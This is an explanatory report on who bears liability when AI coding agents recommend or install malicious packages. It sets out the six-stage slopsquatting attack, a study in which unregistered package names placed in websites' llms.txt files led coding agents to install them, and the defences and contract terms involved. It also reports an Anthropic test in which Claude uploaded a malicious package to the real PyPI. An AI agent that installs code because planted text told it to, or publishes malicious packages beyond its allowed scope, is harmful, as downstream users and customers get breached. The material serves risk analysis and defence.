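# Who is liable when an AI-recommended software component causes a breach

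## What happens when an AI recommends a bad component, and who is involved?

Much of the code that AI coding tools write refers to software that other people have already written. A tool building a photo gallery, for example, will usually name an existing component for resizing images rather than write that code itself, and many tools then download and install the component too. If the component is malicious or has a security hole, an attacker may gain access to the computer that runs it or to the data of everyone who relies on the finished product.

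Apart from the attacker, four parties could bear the loss from a breach: the company that trained the language model (the model developer), the company that sells the coding tool built on it (the tool vendor, which is sometimes also the model developer), the public service that hosted the component (the registry), and the person or firm that ran or shipped the code (the user).

### Packages, registries and install commands

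Most components come as packages, which are bundles of code with a specific function that their authors publish for others to reuse. Authors publish them on registries, and the two largest are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) counts about 4.2 million registered names on npm and 857,000 on PyPI. Anyone with an email address can add a package, and neither registry reviews first-time uploads.

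A programmer installs a package by typing a short command, such as "npm install express". A program called a package manager finds the package in the registry and downloads it, along with any other packages it needs to work. These are its dependencies, and they usually have dependencies of their own. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, gives the example of express, a popular toolkit for web servers. A programmer can write a working server in ten lines of code, but installing express downloads 68 packages, only one of which the programmer named. ENISA wants programmers to examine all of this code about as closely as their own, which a small company will struggle to do by hand.

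Installing a malicious package can be enough to cause damage. For years, npm automatically ran the setup scripts that packages carry, so a malicious package could run code before anyone used it. Since version 12, released in July 2026, npm runs these scripts only if the user allows them, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). Older versions lack this protection, and Python's installer, pip, still runs a package's own setup file when the package arrives as source code, as pip's *setup.py* documentation describes. Even if a malicious package can't run code during installation, it can do so when a program loads it.

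### From prompt to breach

The chain of events is easiest to follow where the model has made up the name. Churilov sets out the attack in six stages, which involve the parties like this:

1. An attacker puts ordinary programming questions to one or more models and collects the package names in the answers that do not exist.
2. The attacker uploads a malicious package to a registry under each of those names.
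3. A user, who has never had any contact with the attacker, asks a coding tool for help with a similar problem.
4. The model behind the tool produces the same invented name, and the tool vendor's product displays it or acts on it.
5. The user's package manager finds the name in the registry and installs the package.
6. The malicious code runs on the user's machine.

Uploads are free, and Churilov puts the cost of the model queries for a large sweep at about $1,160. The attacker doesn't need to break into the model or the registry. Apart from the invented name, every part of the chain works as its owner intended, which is one reason blame is hard to assign.

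These six stages end on the user's machine, but the larger losses tend to come later. Malicious code typically looks for passwords and access keys, and the keys may open the servers where the user keeps its customers' data. The user may also build the package into a product and ship it. Either way, the harm reaches the end customer, who has dealt only with the user and may never have heard of the registry or the model.

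The package author is also in the chain. Honest packages often come from volunteers who give the code away, but a package under a name the AI invented comes from the attacker. The attacker should be the first to pay, but registries accept anonymous uploads, as Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues point out in *Package Hallucinations* (2025). Because a victim can't recover anything from a defendant nobody can find, the dispute in practice is among everyone else in the chain.

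### Invented, hijacked and outdated packages

Researchers call a model's reference to a non-existent package a package hallucination. These made up 3.6–5.0% of package mentions in Churilov's tests of five recent models. Models also tend to invent the same name in response to similar questions, so an attacker can predict which names to claim. Li and Gao (2025) found in *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* that models also invent web domains, accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub and plugins for automated build systems, many of which an attacker could claim in the same way.

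Bar Lanyado of the security company Lasso documented the attack in 2023, before it had a name. Seth Larson, a programmer, suggested the word "slopsquatting" in April 2025 while he and another programmer, Andrew Nesbitt, were discussing registries' logs of failed lookups, which show what non-existent packages people are trying to install. Nesbitt then posted the word on the social network Mastodon. In the post, which Simon Willison reproduces on his blog, Nesbitt called slopsquatting "the AI brother of typosquatting", the much older trick of registering misspelled versions of popular package names.

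Checking that a package exists before installing it works only until an attacker registers the name, because after that the package does exist. Spracklen and colleagues add that an attacker can write convincing documentation and set up a fake project page, so even a programmer who looks into the package may be reassured. This weakens the claim that the user should have checked, an argument that will come up early in such a case.

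The case is different when the model recommends a real package, perhaps exactly the right one, that is later compromised. GitHub, which runs npm, describes how this usually happens in its 2026 post *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions*. Attackers often begin by phishing the package's maintainer, then take over the account and publish a malicious version under the trusted name. The malware steals credentials that let it spread to other packages. The JavaScript package axios was compromised this way, and *npm's defaults are bad* (Nesbitt, 2026) recounts how the compromised release pulled in a second package that carried the malware. A model that recommended axios the week before had given good advice. It is hard to see what the model developer did wrong, so attention shifts to the maintainer's account, the registry's controls and how quickly the user's systems take in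 new versions.

Other real packages are malicious from their first day. The package crossenv imitated the legitimate cross-env, and a model that picks the imitation makes a mistake much closer to inventing a name. Some names are also hard to classify as invented or real. Churilov found at least 23 package names that models still suggest even though the registries had already removed malware published under them.

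Finally, a package may be legitimate but outdated or vulnerable. ENISA's example is node-serialize, which has a critical security flaw and no maintainer. Its last version is eleven years old and the recommended remedy is not to use it, but people still download it every week. Language models are prone to recommending such packages because their training data ends at some date. Li and Gao built a set of 439,138 prompts, tested four models from the GPT and Llama families, and found that the models frequently recommended vulnerable components. Those models are now old, and newer ones may do so at different rates, but the cause remains for any tool that does not look up current information.

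If an AI recommends a vulnerable package, an attacker still has to find the flaw in the running product and exploit it. ENISA notes that this is less likely if the product never calls the faulty function. An injured customer may therefore have trouble proving that this particular flaw let the attacker in, but it may be much easier to prove that the user or the vendor could have known about it, because public databases list such flaws. The difficulties are roughly reversed when an attacker has just registered a package under a name the AI invented, because the package plainly caused the harm but no database had a warning about it yet.

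### Suggesting a package and installing one

A chat assistant prints an install command, and a person decides whether to run it. Spracklen and colleagues regard an invented package name inside such a command as the most dangerous kind of hallucination, because following the advice immediately downloads the malware. A coding agent, by contrast, can run the command itself. According to *PackMonitor* (2026), a paper on preventing hallucinated names, if the package is malicious, the attacker's code may run inside the agent's own working environment, where it can steal data and reach other systems.

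The law may well treat an AI that suggests a component differently from an agent that installs one. A suggestion resembles advice, and the company behind it can argue that the user, often a professional, made an independent decision. When an agent installs the component, the vendor's product has carried out the action, and the user may have only switched the agent on or clicked "approve".

How much the user decides depends on the product and its settings. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode, in which it asks the user before running most commands, and an auto mode, in which a second model (a classifier) reviews the commands instead. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode by default allows the agent to install packages listed in a project's manifest, the file that declares what the project needs. Auto mode also allows most edits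 to the project's files, so the agent may have added a package to the manifest itself. The cloud version of OpenAI's agent Codex is stricter. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a setup phase that installs specified packages, followed by a working phase that is offline unless the user enables internet access. By default, then, the agent cannot download a package whose name it invents during the working phase.

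Anthropic made auto mode the default on several of its plans in August 2026, partly because users had been approving 97% of permission prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the company replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. An install command with a plausible package name looks much less suspicious than those commands. A vendor that argues responsibility passed to the user on approval will have to address this kind of evidence, particularly if the vendor published it.

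### A fictional case: the photo app

The following case is invented, and it will serve to compare the different bodies of law. A firm of ten people sells a photo-storage app to customers in the EU and the United States. It uses a coding agent from a tool vendor, which runs on a model from a separate model developer. While adding a feature, the agent installs a package whose name the model has made up and an attacker has registered. Nobody at the firm looks at the name. The package steals the keys to the firm's storage, and four losses follow:

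- (a) The attacker erases the photos of 2,000 consumers.
- (b) The email addresses of 50,000 people leak.
- (c) The firm itself loses €300,000 in recovery costs and missed sales.
- (d) A business customer that depends on the app loses €100,000 because the service is down.

In a variant, a hobbyist who sells nothing uses the same agent at home. The agent installs the same package, which wipes the hobbyist's computer. The hobbyist is both the user and the victim, and is also a consumer.

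The example deliberately includes different kinds of loss. The person whose photos were erased has lost something they had. Someone whose address was leaked may lose no money. The business customer has lost money without any injury to a person or damage to its property. Lawyers call this pure economic loss, and many legal systems are reluctant to award compensation for it outside a contract.

### Kinds of responsibility

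Contract is the most direct source of responsibility, because the parties have agreed to it themselves. The photo firm has accepted the tool vendor's terms, and the firm's customers have accepted the firm's. These terms can promise, limit or exclude compensation. The firm's contract with the vendor does not by itself create one between the vendor and the 2,000 consumers.

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care, and a person can sue for it without having a contract with the defendant. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and caused the loss as a result. A consumer might argue that the firm should have reviewed new packages, or that the vendor should have made its agent refuse packages published only days earlier. Because the technology is so new, what counts as reasonable care is open to argument.

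Under strict liability, the producer of a defective product pays for the harm the defect causes, however careful the producer was, as long as the law covers that type of harm. Instead of arguing about care, the parties argue about whether an app or a language model is a product at all, what makes it defective, and whether erased photos are a covered harm.

A regulatory duty is an obligation that a statute imposes and a public authority enforces, such as checking a product's components before selling it. The authority can fine a firm or order it to fix the product, but the fine does not go to the people whose photos are gone. They still need their own claim, although the firm's failure to meet the duty may help them prove it.

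More than one party may be liable for the same loss. Suppose a court holds both the photo firm and the tool vendor liable for the business customer's €100,000 loss and attributes 30% of the blame to the vendor. Under joint and several liability, the customer can collect the full €100,000 from either of them, so if the firm has gone bankrupt, the vendor pays everything. If the firm has paid the full amount, it can try to recover €30,000 from the vendor through a recourse claim, unless it gave up that right when it accepted the vendor's terms.

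## How often does this happen, and which party could have stopped it?

How a court divides a loss between the photo firm, the tool vendor and the others depends partly on facts that engineers can measure. A party has a decent excuse if it could not have expected an invented package name, but not if it skipped an easy and effective check. Researchers have measured fairly well how often models invent names, but the evidence on the checks is patchier. The best experiments on what a model developer can do use models far smaller than those behind commercial tools, and there is little data on what registries and users can do.

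### How often models invent a name

In 2024, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models on Python and JavaScript questions. The commercial models invented about 5% of the packages they named, and the open ones about 21%. Together they named 205,474 different packages that did not exist. When the researchers repeated a prompt, about 45% of the invented names came back every time.

Churilov ran the same kind of test on five newer models in April 2026, using about 40,000 questions from the earlier study. About half the questions came from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow, and a language model wrote the rest. Each model answered each question once, for 199,840 answers in total. In November, Churilov looked up the suspicious names in the live registries using two methods, repeated the check a day later, and compared the creation dates of existing packages with the dates of the answers. A name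 therefore still counts as invented if someone registered it after a model suggested it.

| Model | Python packages | JavaScript packages | All packages named | Answers with an invented name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.38% | 2.04% | 3.63% | 2.34% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.13% | 1.67% | 4.09% | 2.75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.64% | 2.74% | 4.77% | 3.39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.51% | 2.93% | 4.80% | 2.66% |
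| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.95% | 2.67% | 5.02% | 2.15% |

GPT-5.4-mini looks best in the last column mainly because it refused, or gave no usable code, for 31.5% of the questions. Per package named, all five models' rates fall between that of the best model of 2024 (3.59%) and that year's commercial average (5.2%). A claimant's lawyer could point out that the commercial rate has hardly moved since Spracklen and colleagues first published their results in June 2024.

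Some of the higher figures in circulation are misleading. The often-quoted "one in five" is an average over all 16 of the 2024 models, most of them open. Churilov's earlier versions gave 4.6–6.1%, partly because they counted correct code as a mistake. For instance, a Python programmer installs a package called opencv-python but loads it as cv2, so a crude check counts cv2 as an invented package. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code*, found that a similar error, counting modules that come with Python as invented packages, can add up to 9.4 percentage points to a Python rate.

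Churilov's figures describe single answers from models that had no tools and have been superseded by newer ones. The questions had also been public since January 2025, so the models may have seen them in training, which would make the measured rates too low. On everyday work, though, the rates may be much lower. Hillah, Richard and Hasnaoui (2026), in *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code*, gave six models a set of realistic programming tasks and found almost no invented packages after allowing for names like cv2. Models seem to invent packages mostly in response to unusual requests, where the programmer is also least likely to recognise a wrong name.

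### What happens to the invented names

The five models in Churilov's test generated 2,282 different nonexistent package names, 104 of which came from all five. Anyone who registers one of the 104 can reach users of four AI companies. Just over half of the 104 differ from the name of a real package by a single character. Churilov suspects that the models learned many of these names from tutorials and forum posts that refer to a package informally. If so, a developer that corrects its own model protects only its own users.

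Someone registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or roughly 1%, within about six months. The list of shared names had been online by accident since April, so Churilov could test whether publicity speeds up registration. The test found no difference between published and unpublished names, but the groups were so small that it could have detected only a jump from about 1% to about 10%.

At least one of the 25 carried malware, which npm later removed. Another openly reserved the name, and a third was empty. Churilov did not inspect the contents of the other 22, and researchers and defenders also register such names. The 23 suggested names with a history of malware are a separate group, because attackers had used them before the test began.

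Based on these numbers, and assuming the registered names come up about as often as the others, roughly one package recommendation in 2,000 would, after six months, point to an invented name that somebody has since registered. About one in 50,000 would point to the single name with confirmed malware. The real risk could be much higher or lower, because attackers prefer names that come up often and nobody has looked inside most of the packages. The risk is small for one programmer, but a vendor whose tools recommend a million packages a day would, at the one-in-50,000 rate, recommend the malicious one about 20 times a day until the registry removed it.

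### Installs inside real companies

The clearest evidence that coding agents install code from unclaimed names on company machines comes from a study published in August 2026. The names were in llms.txt, a file many websites now carry to describe themselves to AI tools, so the models did not have to invent them. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) reports that researchers at an Israeli startup scanned 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms. They found 8,265 such files, counting a longer variant that some sites also offer. Of these, 120 files, each on a different site, pointed to packages or web domains that nobody had registered.

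The researchers then registered a handful of the names and uploaded packages that did nothing except contact their server. The first contact from a Fortune 500 company arrived within an hour. A few dozen more followed from startups and other Fortune 500 companies. The packages also recorded which program had started each installation, and these programs included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

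TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists several ways such a name can end up in a company's documentation, including a typing error, a package that its author renamed or abandoned, and AI-written text. In each case, the website's owner published a bad instruction and the agent followed it, so the owner is a possible defendant besides the usual four. The model developer also has a stronger defense, because its model repeated what looked like an official source. This helps the tool vendor less, because the vendor decides whether text from a website can lead straight to an installation.

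The study doesn't show how often agents do this, since nobody knows how many of them read the files and installed nothing. Download counts are an even weaker guide, because some downloads may be automated. Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* reports that Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing, and it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of those downloads may have come from automated systems, as at least one did in an accident during an Anthropic test, described in Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real*. Claude found a document that told programmers to install a non-existent Python package, and uploaded a malicious package under that name to the real PyPI. Fifteen outside systems downloaded it in about an hour, including a security company's scanner that routinely installs PyPI packages.

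It is harder to find a documented breach with a named victim and a loss that investigators traced to an AI's recommendation. Churchill (2026), in *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist*, reports a near miss at the software firm Softjourn. An AI agent recommended an invented package name that an attacker had already registered, and an engineer stopped just before installing the package. The account is second-hand and appears in a vendor's newsletter. The lack of confirmed cases may also be poor evidence of how many have occurred, because a firm that investigates stolen keys will look for the malicious package but may have no record of whether a person or a model first proposed it.

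### What the model developer can do

The most complete technical fix works while the model is writing. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, choosing each from many candidates. When the model writes an install command, the method in *PackMonitor* blocks every candidate that cannot lead to a name on a list of real packages. *PackMonitor* tested this on five open models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, and the share of package names that were invented fell from between 3% and 8% to zero for all five. Answers took 7–28% longer, which added less than 0.6 seconds to each, and the models' scores on a standard programming test did not change.

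The result covers only packages that follow the command "pip install" in a chat answer. The researchers did not test names that an agent writes into a project's manifest. The method also depends on a list of packages, which needs regular updates because new packages appear constantly. An update that copies the registry will include any invented name that an attacker has registered since the last update. A developer could use a list of vetted packages instead, but someone would have to vet them.

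A company that runs its model on its own servers can add the blocking method itself. A company that releases the model's weights can't enforce the block, because the blocking takes place on whatever machine runs the model, so the tool vendor or the user has to add it.

A fix made by retraining stays in the model wherever it is deployed, but it has reduced coding performance. Spracklen and colleagues retrained two open models on examples without invented packages. In one of them, DeepSeek-Coder, the rate of invented packages fell from 16.1% to 2.7%, but the model's score on the programming test dropped from 72.6% to 45.7%. No vendor would accept that loss. Newer training methods may do much better, but an injured customer who argues that the developer should have trained the problem away would need evidence of a method that does.

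A developer can also give the model a list of relevant real packages along with the question. Djire and colleagues tested this on eight small open models in four programming languages, and the average rate of invented packages fell from 29.7% to 18.1%. In JavaScript, however, the rate rose for seven of the eight models, and the average across all eight rose by 12.7 points. The researchers think the way their system searched npm may be to blame. A developer that adopted the technique without testing it in each language could therefore increase the rate of invented packages in some of them.

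The model can also check and revise its own answer, but this made answers take 5–94% longer in the *PackMonitor* tests. Some of the models in the 2024 study, including ChatGPT, recognised package names they had invented with about 80% accuracy. Self-checking helped less in Djire and colleagues' tests, where the average error rate fell from 29.7% to 25.6%. Asking a larger model may not help much either if the two models are related. In *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, 2026), a larger Llama model also failed on about 84% of the cases that a small Llama model had got wrong.

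Except for ChatGPT, the models in these experiments were open, and most were small. A large developer can repeat the experiments on its own products and may well have done so. In a lawsuit, its internal results would probably matter more than the published ones.

### What the tool vendor can do

Coding tools seem to be much more accurate when they look things up before acting. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with code repositories rather than packages. Users asked for a project by its short name, and the tool had to work out the full address, including the owner's account. The agent in the command-line version of Cursor, a coding tool, got the address right 93.4% of the time when it searched the web first. Without a search it was wrong 99.1% of the time, and it skipped the search in 32% of runs.

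The gap is so wide partly because the projects were new, so the models were unlikely to have learned their addresses in training. On famous old projects, models without tools were wrong in only 0.9% of cases. But new projects are the ones programmers most need help with and the ones attackers would look for.

Whether the agent searched depended on the model and the user's wording. When users told it to "clone" a project, it almost always searched if it ran on GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash, and almost never if it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The pattern roughly reversed when users asked it to print the command for cloning the project. No ordinary user could know this, so it is difficult to blame users for their wording.

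Spira and colleagues call the application the critical variable, and its vendor can require a search before every download. But the model clearly matters too. With the same Cursor tool and the same recent projects, the agent made no mistakes on Claude Opus 4.5 and was wrong 71.5% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. A vendor that chooses a model that doesn't search reliably, and adds no rule to compensate, seems to share responsibility with the company that trained it.

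#### Why an existence check is not enough

The simplest lookup checks whether a package exists in the registry. It doesn't catch an invented package once an attacker has registered the name, and before then, trying to install the package only produces an error. The check can still keep an invented name out of a project's files or documentation, where it could remain for months until someone registered it.

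Rubino, in *I benchmarked 10 LLMs on slopsquatting*, reports much better results. Connecting a lookup service cut the share of fake packages that the models accepted from 0–87%, depending on the model, to 0–3%. However, the service is Rubino's own, and the test used 30 names already known to be fake, which would be easier to catch than a name an attacker had just registered.

A model can also recommend a real package that is the wrong one. *Slopsquatting* (Schipper, 2026) gives the example of a model that recommends installing "tabula" to extract tables from PDF files. That package exists, but it formats text tables and was last released in 2012. The right one is tabula-py. Schipper also looked up four names that a recent paper had given as typical examples of invented packages, and all four were on PyPI.

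Raj and Sahu found that half of the 179 package mentions their software flagged as suspicious involved names already on PyPI, so checking whether the package exists would have missed them. That share probably overstates the danger, because the most frequent of these names, "pil" (36 flags), is also how correct code refers to the image package Pillow. An agent that guessed the install name from such code would still fetch the wrong package.

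#### Package age and approval prompts

A tool has to inspect the package itself to catch a squatted name. Hillah and colleagues added a check for packages that are new and have no named author. On 100 prompts about obscure or made-up libraries, the check raised ten warnings that a registry lookup would not have raised, all about two real packages. Neither package was in the main public database of malicious packages, and both may be legitimate. The software gave each warning a probability of only about 30%, so a tool should pause and ask someone to look rather than refuse outright.

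Raj and Sahu's software relied mostly on how many maintainers a package has and whether it links to GitHub, both of which an attacker can fake in an afternoon. A package's age is harder to fake, because an attacker who registers a name and waits gives security companies more time to find the malware. A minimum age for new versions would also hold back a hijacked release of a trusted package such as axios, but it would delay urgent security fixes too unless the vendor made an exception for them.

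If the tool pauses, it has to ask someone whether to continue. In the Anthropic experiment described earlier, paid testers let most of the clearly dangerous commands through, so a prompt that just shows an install command is weak protection. Adding "this package is three days old and has no named author" might work better because it gives the user a reason to stop, but this hasn't been tested.

### What the registry can do

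A registry can block particular names from being registered. PyPI keeps a list of prohibited names and treats some variant spellings as the same name. In April 2026, Churilov sent PyPI an earlier list of names that all five models had invented. It included more than 100 PyPI names, and PyPI replied that outsiders could still register 41 of them. Some of the listed names later turned out to belong to real packages, so PyPI's rules don't account for all the unavailable names. On npm, the security company Socket found that 12 of 18 names were open to registration. Four of the other six had a prefix that belongs to an existing organisation, which outsiders cannot publish under.

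Blocking the invented names that models share looks much more practical than blocking every invented name, which is hopeless because the 2024 models alone produced more than 200,000. In Churilov's data, the 104 names that all five models invented account for about 42% of all mentions of invented names. A registry could reserve those 104 in a day, and the main drawback would be that an honest programmer might occasionally want one. It would have to repeat this as new models came out, and real users may ask for different packages from those in the test. Registries' logs of failed lookups could help them choose which names to reserve.

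Registries already remove malware once they learn of it. When npm takes down a malicious package, it can leave a harmless placeholder under the same name so that another attacker cannot claim it. Thirteen of the names that the models suggested led to such placeholders. npm can do this only after someone has noticed the malware, and reporting a risk in advance can be difficult. Churilov found that npm's security mailbox no longer accepted outside reports and that its support site directed them to a bug-bounty programme that did not suit academic findings. If a registry's liability depends on what it knew, it could have trouble justifying a closed mailbox.

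Checks on who is publishing a package mainly guard against hijacking. Trusted Publishing, for example, lets a project release new versions directly from its own automated build system, without a stored password that someone could steal. It doesn't help against a package under an invented name, because the attacker is that package's publisher. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, also reports that a flaw in npm's version of the feature exposed more than 1,500 packages with about 10 million downloads.

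### What the user can do

Spracklen and colleagues recommend several precautions for firms that use AI-written code, but don't measure how well any of them works. One is pinning each package, which means recording its exact version and a digital fingerprint of its contents so that the package manager rejects anything else. Pinning would protect the photo firm from a hijacked update to a package it already uses, but it would not have helped with the invented package, because the firm would have pinned the malware.

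An allowlist would have stopped that package. Some companies let their machines install packages only from an internal registry of approved ones. An invented name then produces an error, whether or not an attacker has registered it. The firm's own staff or a security company it pays must approve the packages, and for a firm of ten people this work could easily cost more than the coding agent. Spracklen and colleagues note that the protection is only as good as the method used to choose which packages to allow.

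The easier option is to look at each new package before installing it. According to Churchill, this saved Softjourn, which requires a manual check of every package that an AI recommends. The engineer saw that the repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads. The check must have taken a few minutes at most. A more patient attacker could have made the package look older and more widely used, and checking one package does not cover its dependencies. Even so, a firm that installed a days-old package without anyone opening its page would struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

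That argument is weaker when the agent installs packages on its own and the vendor markets it as needing no supervision. It is weaker still when the user is a hobbyist, who has no internal registry or package policy and may not know that a package might have been published only three days ago.

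## What do the developer's and vendor's contracts say?

When the photo firm signed up for its coding agent, it accepted terms that settle much of its dispute with the company it pays for the agent. The big developers' terms make the customer responsible for checking the agent's output and cap what the customer can claim. For a small firm, the cap may be a few per cent of a serious loss, or much less.

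OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents as well as models, so each can be both the model developer and the tool vendor. Each has one contract for businesses and others for individuals that vary by region.

### Who has to check the output

The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement makes business customers "solely responsible" for how they use output and for judging whether it is accurate and suitable. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* also make customers judge accuracy and suitability, and leave them to decide when a person should review the output. Customers must also warn their own users not to rely on factual statements without checking them. A vendor that builds a tool on Claude must therefore give its users this warning, which presumably covers the claim that a software package exists.

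The terms for individuals also cover an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which apply outside Europe, make the user responsible for all "Actions", including software manipulation that Claude carries out on the user's behalf. This clearly includes installing a package. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make users responsible for supervising "dots and related agentic features" and for what these do. It is less clear whether that clause covers Codex, which has its own clause warning only that generated code may be subject to other people's licences. A customer could argue that OpenAI considered the risks of generated code and mentioned only licensing, but the general rule on checking output would still apply.

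The governing contract can depend on the subscription plan. Anthropic applies its consumer terms to Claude Code when someone uses it through a Free, Pro or Max plan. If a programmer at the photo firm ran the agent on a personal subscription, those terms might govern the firm's loss. The UK version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) and the Irish-law version both forbid business use and rule out claims for lost business.

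### Warranties, caps and indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to pay if an outsider sues the other party. The table compares the indemnities and the main limits in the two companies' contracts, including OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover individuals. "Europe" here means the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK. "IP" means intellectual property, such as copyright.

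| Contract | Promise of quality | Excluded losses | Cap on the rest | Indemnities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, business (May 2025) | Service matches its documentation | Indirect losses, lost profits | 12 months' fees, except for gross negligence | OpenAI covers IP claims; customer covers claims about its apps and content |
| Anthropic, business (as posted in November 2026) | None | Indirect losses, lost revenue, lost data | 12 months' fees | Anthropic covers IP claims; customer covers claims about its inputs and misuse |
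| OpenAI, individuals outside Europe (January 2026) | None | Indirect losses, lost profits, lost data | 12 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | Business users cover OpenAI |
| OpenAI, individuals in Europe (undated) | Reasonable skill and care | Unforeseeable losses, unless OpenAI broke the terms | None for consumers; 12 months' payments or $100 for business use | Business users cover OpenAI |
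| Anthropic, individuals outside Europe (October 2025) | None | All, including direct losses | 6 months' payments or $100, whichever is greater | User covers Anthropic |
| Anthropic, UK consumers (October 2025) | Legal minimum | Unforeseeable losses, business losses | 6 months' payments or £100, whichever is greater | None |
| Anthropic, consumers under Irish law (undated) | Legal minimum | Unforeseeable losses, business losses | 6 months' payments or €100, whichever is greater | None |

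OpenAI has since replaced its business agreement with a version dated 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, the newer version still excludes indirect losses and caps claims at twelve months' fees.

OpenAI's promise that its service will match the documentation could matter a great deal to a business customer. The documentation says the cloud version of Codex is offline by default during its working phase. If Codex downloaded a malicious package during that phase, the customer could argue that OpenAI broke its promise. Anthropic makes no comparable promise to its business customers, so a customer whose agent behaved unexpectedly would probably have to argue negligence. Anthropic's liability cap also applies to claims of negligence and strict liability.

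### How much of its loss could the photo firm recover?

Suppose five of the firm's ten people write code, and the firm pays fees of €100 a month for each of those five. A cap of twelve months' fees would normally limit what the firm could recover to €6,000, which is 2% of loss (c), the firm's own loss of €300,000.

The exclusions apply before the cap. If €120,000 of the loss is missed sales, a ban on claiming lost profits or revenue rules out most or all of that claim. The photo firm spent the other €180,000 on recovery, and the vendor may argue that some of this is indirect loss too. Courts have accepted such arguments after data breaches. In *Silverpop Systems v. Leading Market Technologies* (2016), a US appeals court treated the lost value of a stolen email list as consequential loss, which the contract excluded. But the cap is so low that the firm would reach it even if it could claim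 only a thirtieth of its recovery costs.

The cap would be higher for a firm that uses the agent heavily and pays by usage. At €2,000 per programmer per month, it rises to €120,000, or 40% of the loss. New agent features often start as betas, when their faults are least well known, and the cap for betas would be far lower. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit liability for beta services to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is *less*, and OpenAI's business agreement excludes all liability for them.

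The firm could recover at most these amounts, and only if it showed that the vendor broke a promise or was careless, which is difficult when the vendor supplied the service "as is". It would probably have to show this in private arbitration. Anthropic sends disputes with European business customers to a single arbitrator in Dublin. For a claim worth at most €6,000, the arbitrator's and lawyers' fees could easily exceed what the firm might win.

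### How the contracts stack

In the photo-app case, the tool vendor buys access to the model from a separate developer, as Cursor does when its agent runs on Claude. If the developer uses Anthropic's business terms, the cap on what the vendor can recover from it depends on everything the vendor has paid for the model in the past year, which could be many millions for a popular tool. It seems the vendor could easily pass the photo firm's €300,000 loss on to the developer.

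But the vendor can pass on only what it has to pay. If its own terms limit the firm's claim to €6,000, the vendor has lost €6,000 and has no reason to ask the developer for more, so the low cap protects both the vendor and the developer. If the same invented name caused breaches at 500 similar firms, they would lose €150 million in total but could claim at most €3 million from the vendor. A vendor that offered more generous terms to win customers would take on much more risk, because the developer could argue that the vendor's payouts to its customers are an indirect loss.

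The photo firm also has contracts with its own customers. It may be able to cap what it owes the business customer for loss (d), the €100,000 of lost income, but it has much less freedom to limit what it owes the 2,000 consumers who lost their photos. The firm is therefore in the worst position in the supply chain, because it owes some of its customers full compensation and can recover very little from the vendor.

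The consumers never agreed to the vendor's or the developer's terms, so those caps don't bind them. If the law gives them a claim, they can sue either company directly for the whole loss. Under the May 2025 agreement, OpenAI's customers must reimburse it for third-party claims related to their applications or content, and OpenAI's definition of content seems to include the model's answers as well as the customer's prompts. The usual cap does not apply to this indemnity. So if the photo firm had bought its agent from OpenAI, and the consumers won €100,000 from OpenAI, OpenAI could try to recover that sum from the firm. The firm would object that OpenAI's own carelessness caused the loss, and US courts often require clear wording before making one party pay for another's negligence.

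Anthropic's business customers must cover only claims about their inputs and about forbidden uses. Under its consumer terms, individuals outside Europe must also cover claims arising from any product they develop with the service. A freelancer in the United States who sells an app built on a Pro plan therefore takes on potentially unlimited liability, while Anthropic would owe the freelancer at most six months' payments or $100, whichever is greater.

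### Copyright claims and security failures

Developers take on some of their customers' legal risk. By the end of 2023, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all offered paying customers protection against intellectual property claims over AI output, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Google Cloud covers claims about both its training data and the output. In April 2026, Google Cloud's (2026) list of products covered by this indemnity included Gemini and Codey, a model for writing code. OpenAI does not cap its protection for output.

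None of these promises covers a customer whose AI-written code let an attacker in. The closest thing in OpenAI's business agreement is an exception that lets the customer claim indirect losses, still only up to the cap, if OpenAI breaches its own security commitments. Those commitments protect OpenAI's services and probably don't cover a malicious package in the customer's app.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains the difference in its terms, but there are several possible reasons. The developer chose the training data, so it knows more than the customer about the copyright risk. It also has a stake in copyright cases, because a ruling against one customer could threaten the whole business. Both companies reserve the right to run the defence when they indemnify a customer. A security claim depends much more on the customer's systems, such as who could read the storage keys and whether backups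 existed. One invented package name could also affect thousands of customers in the same week.

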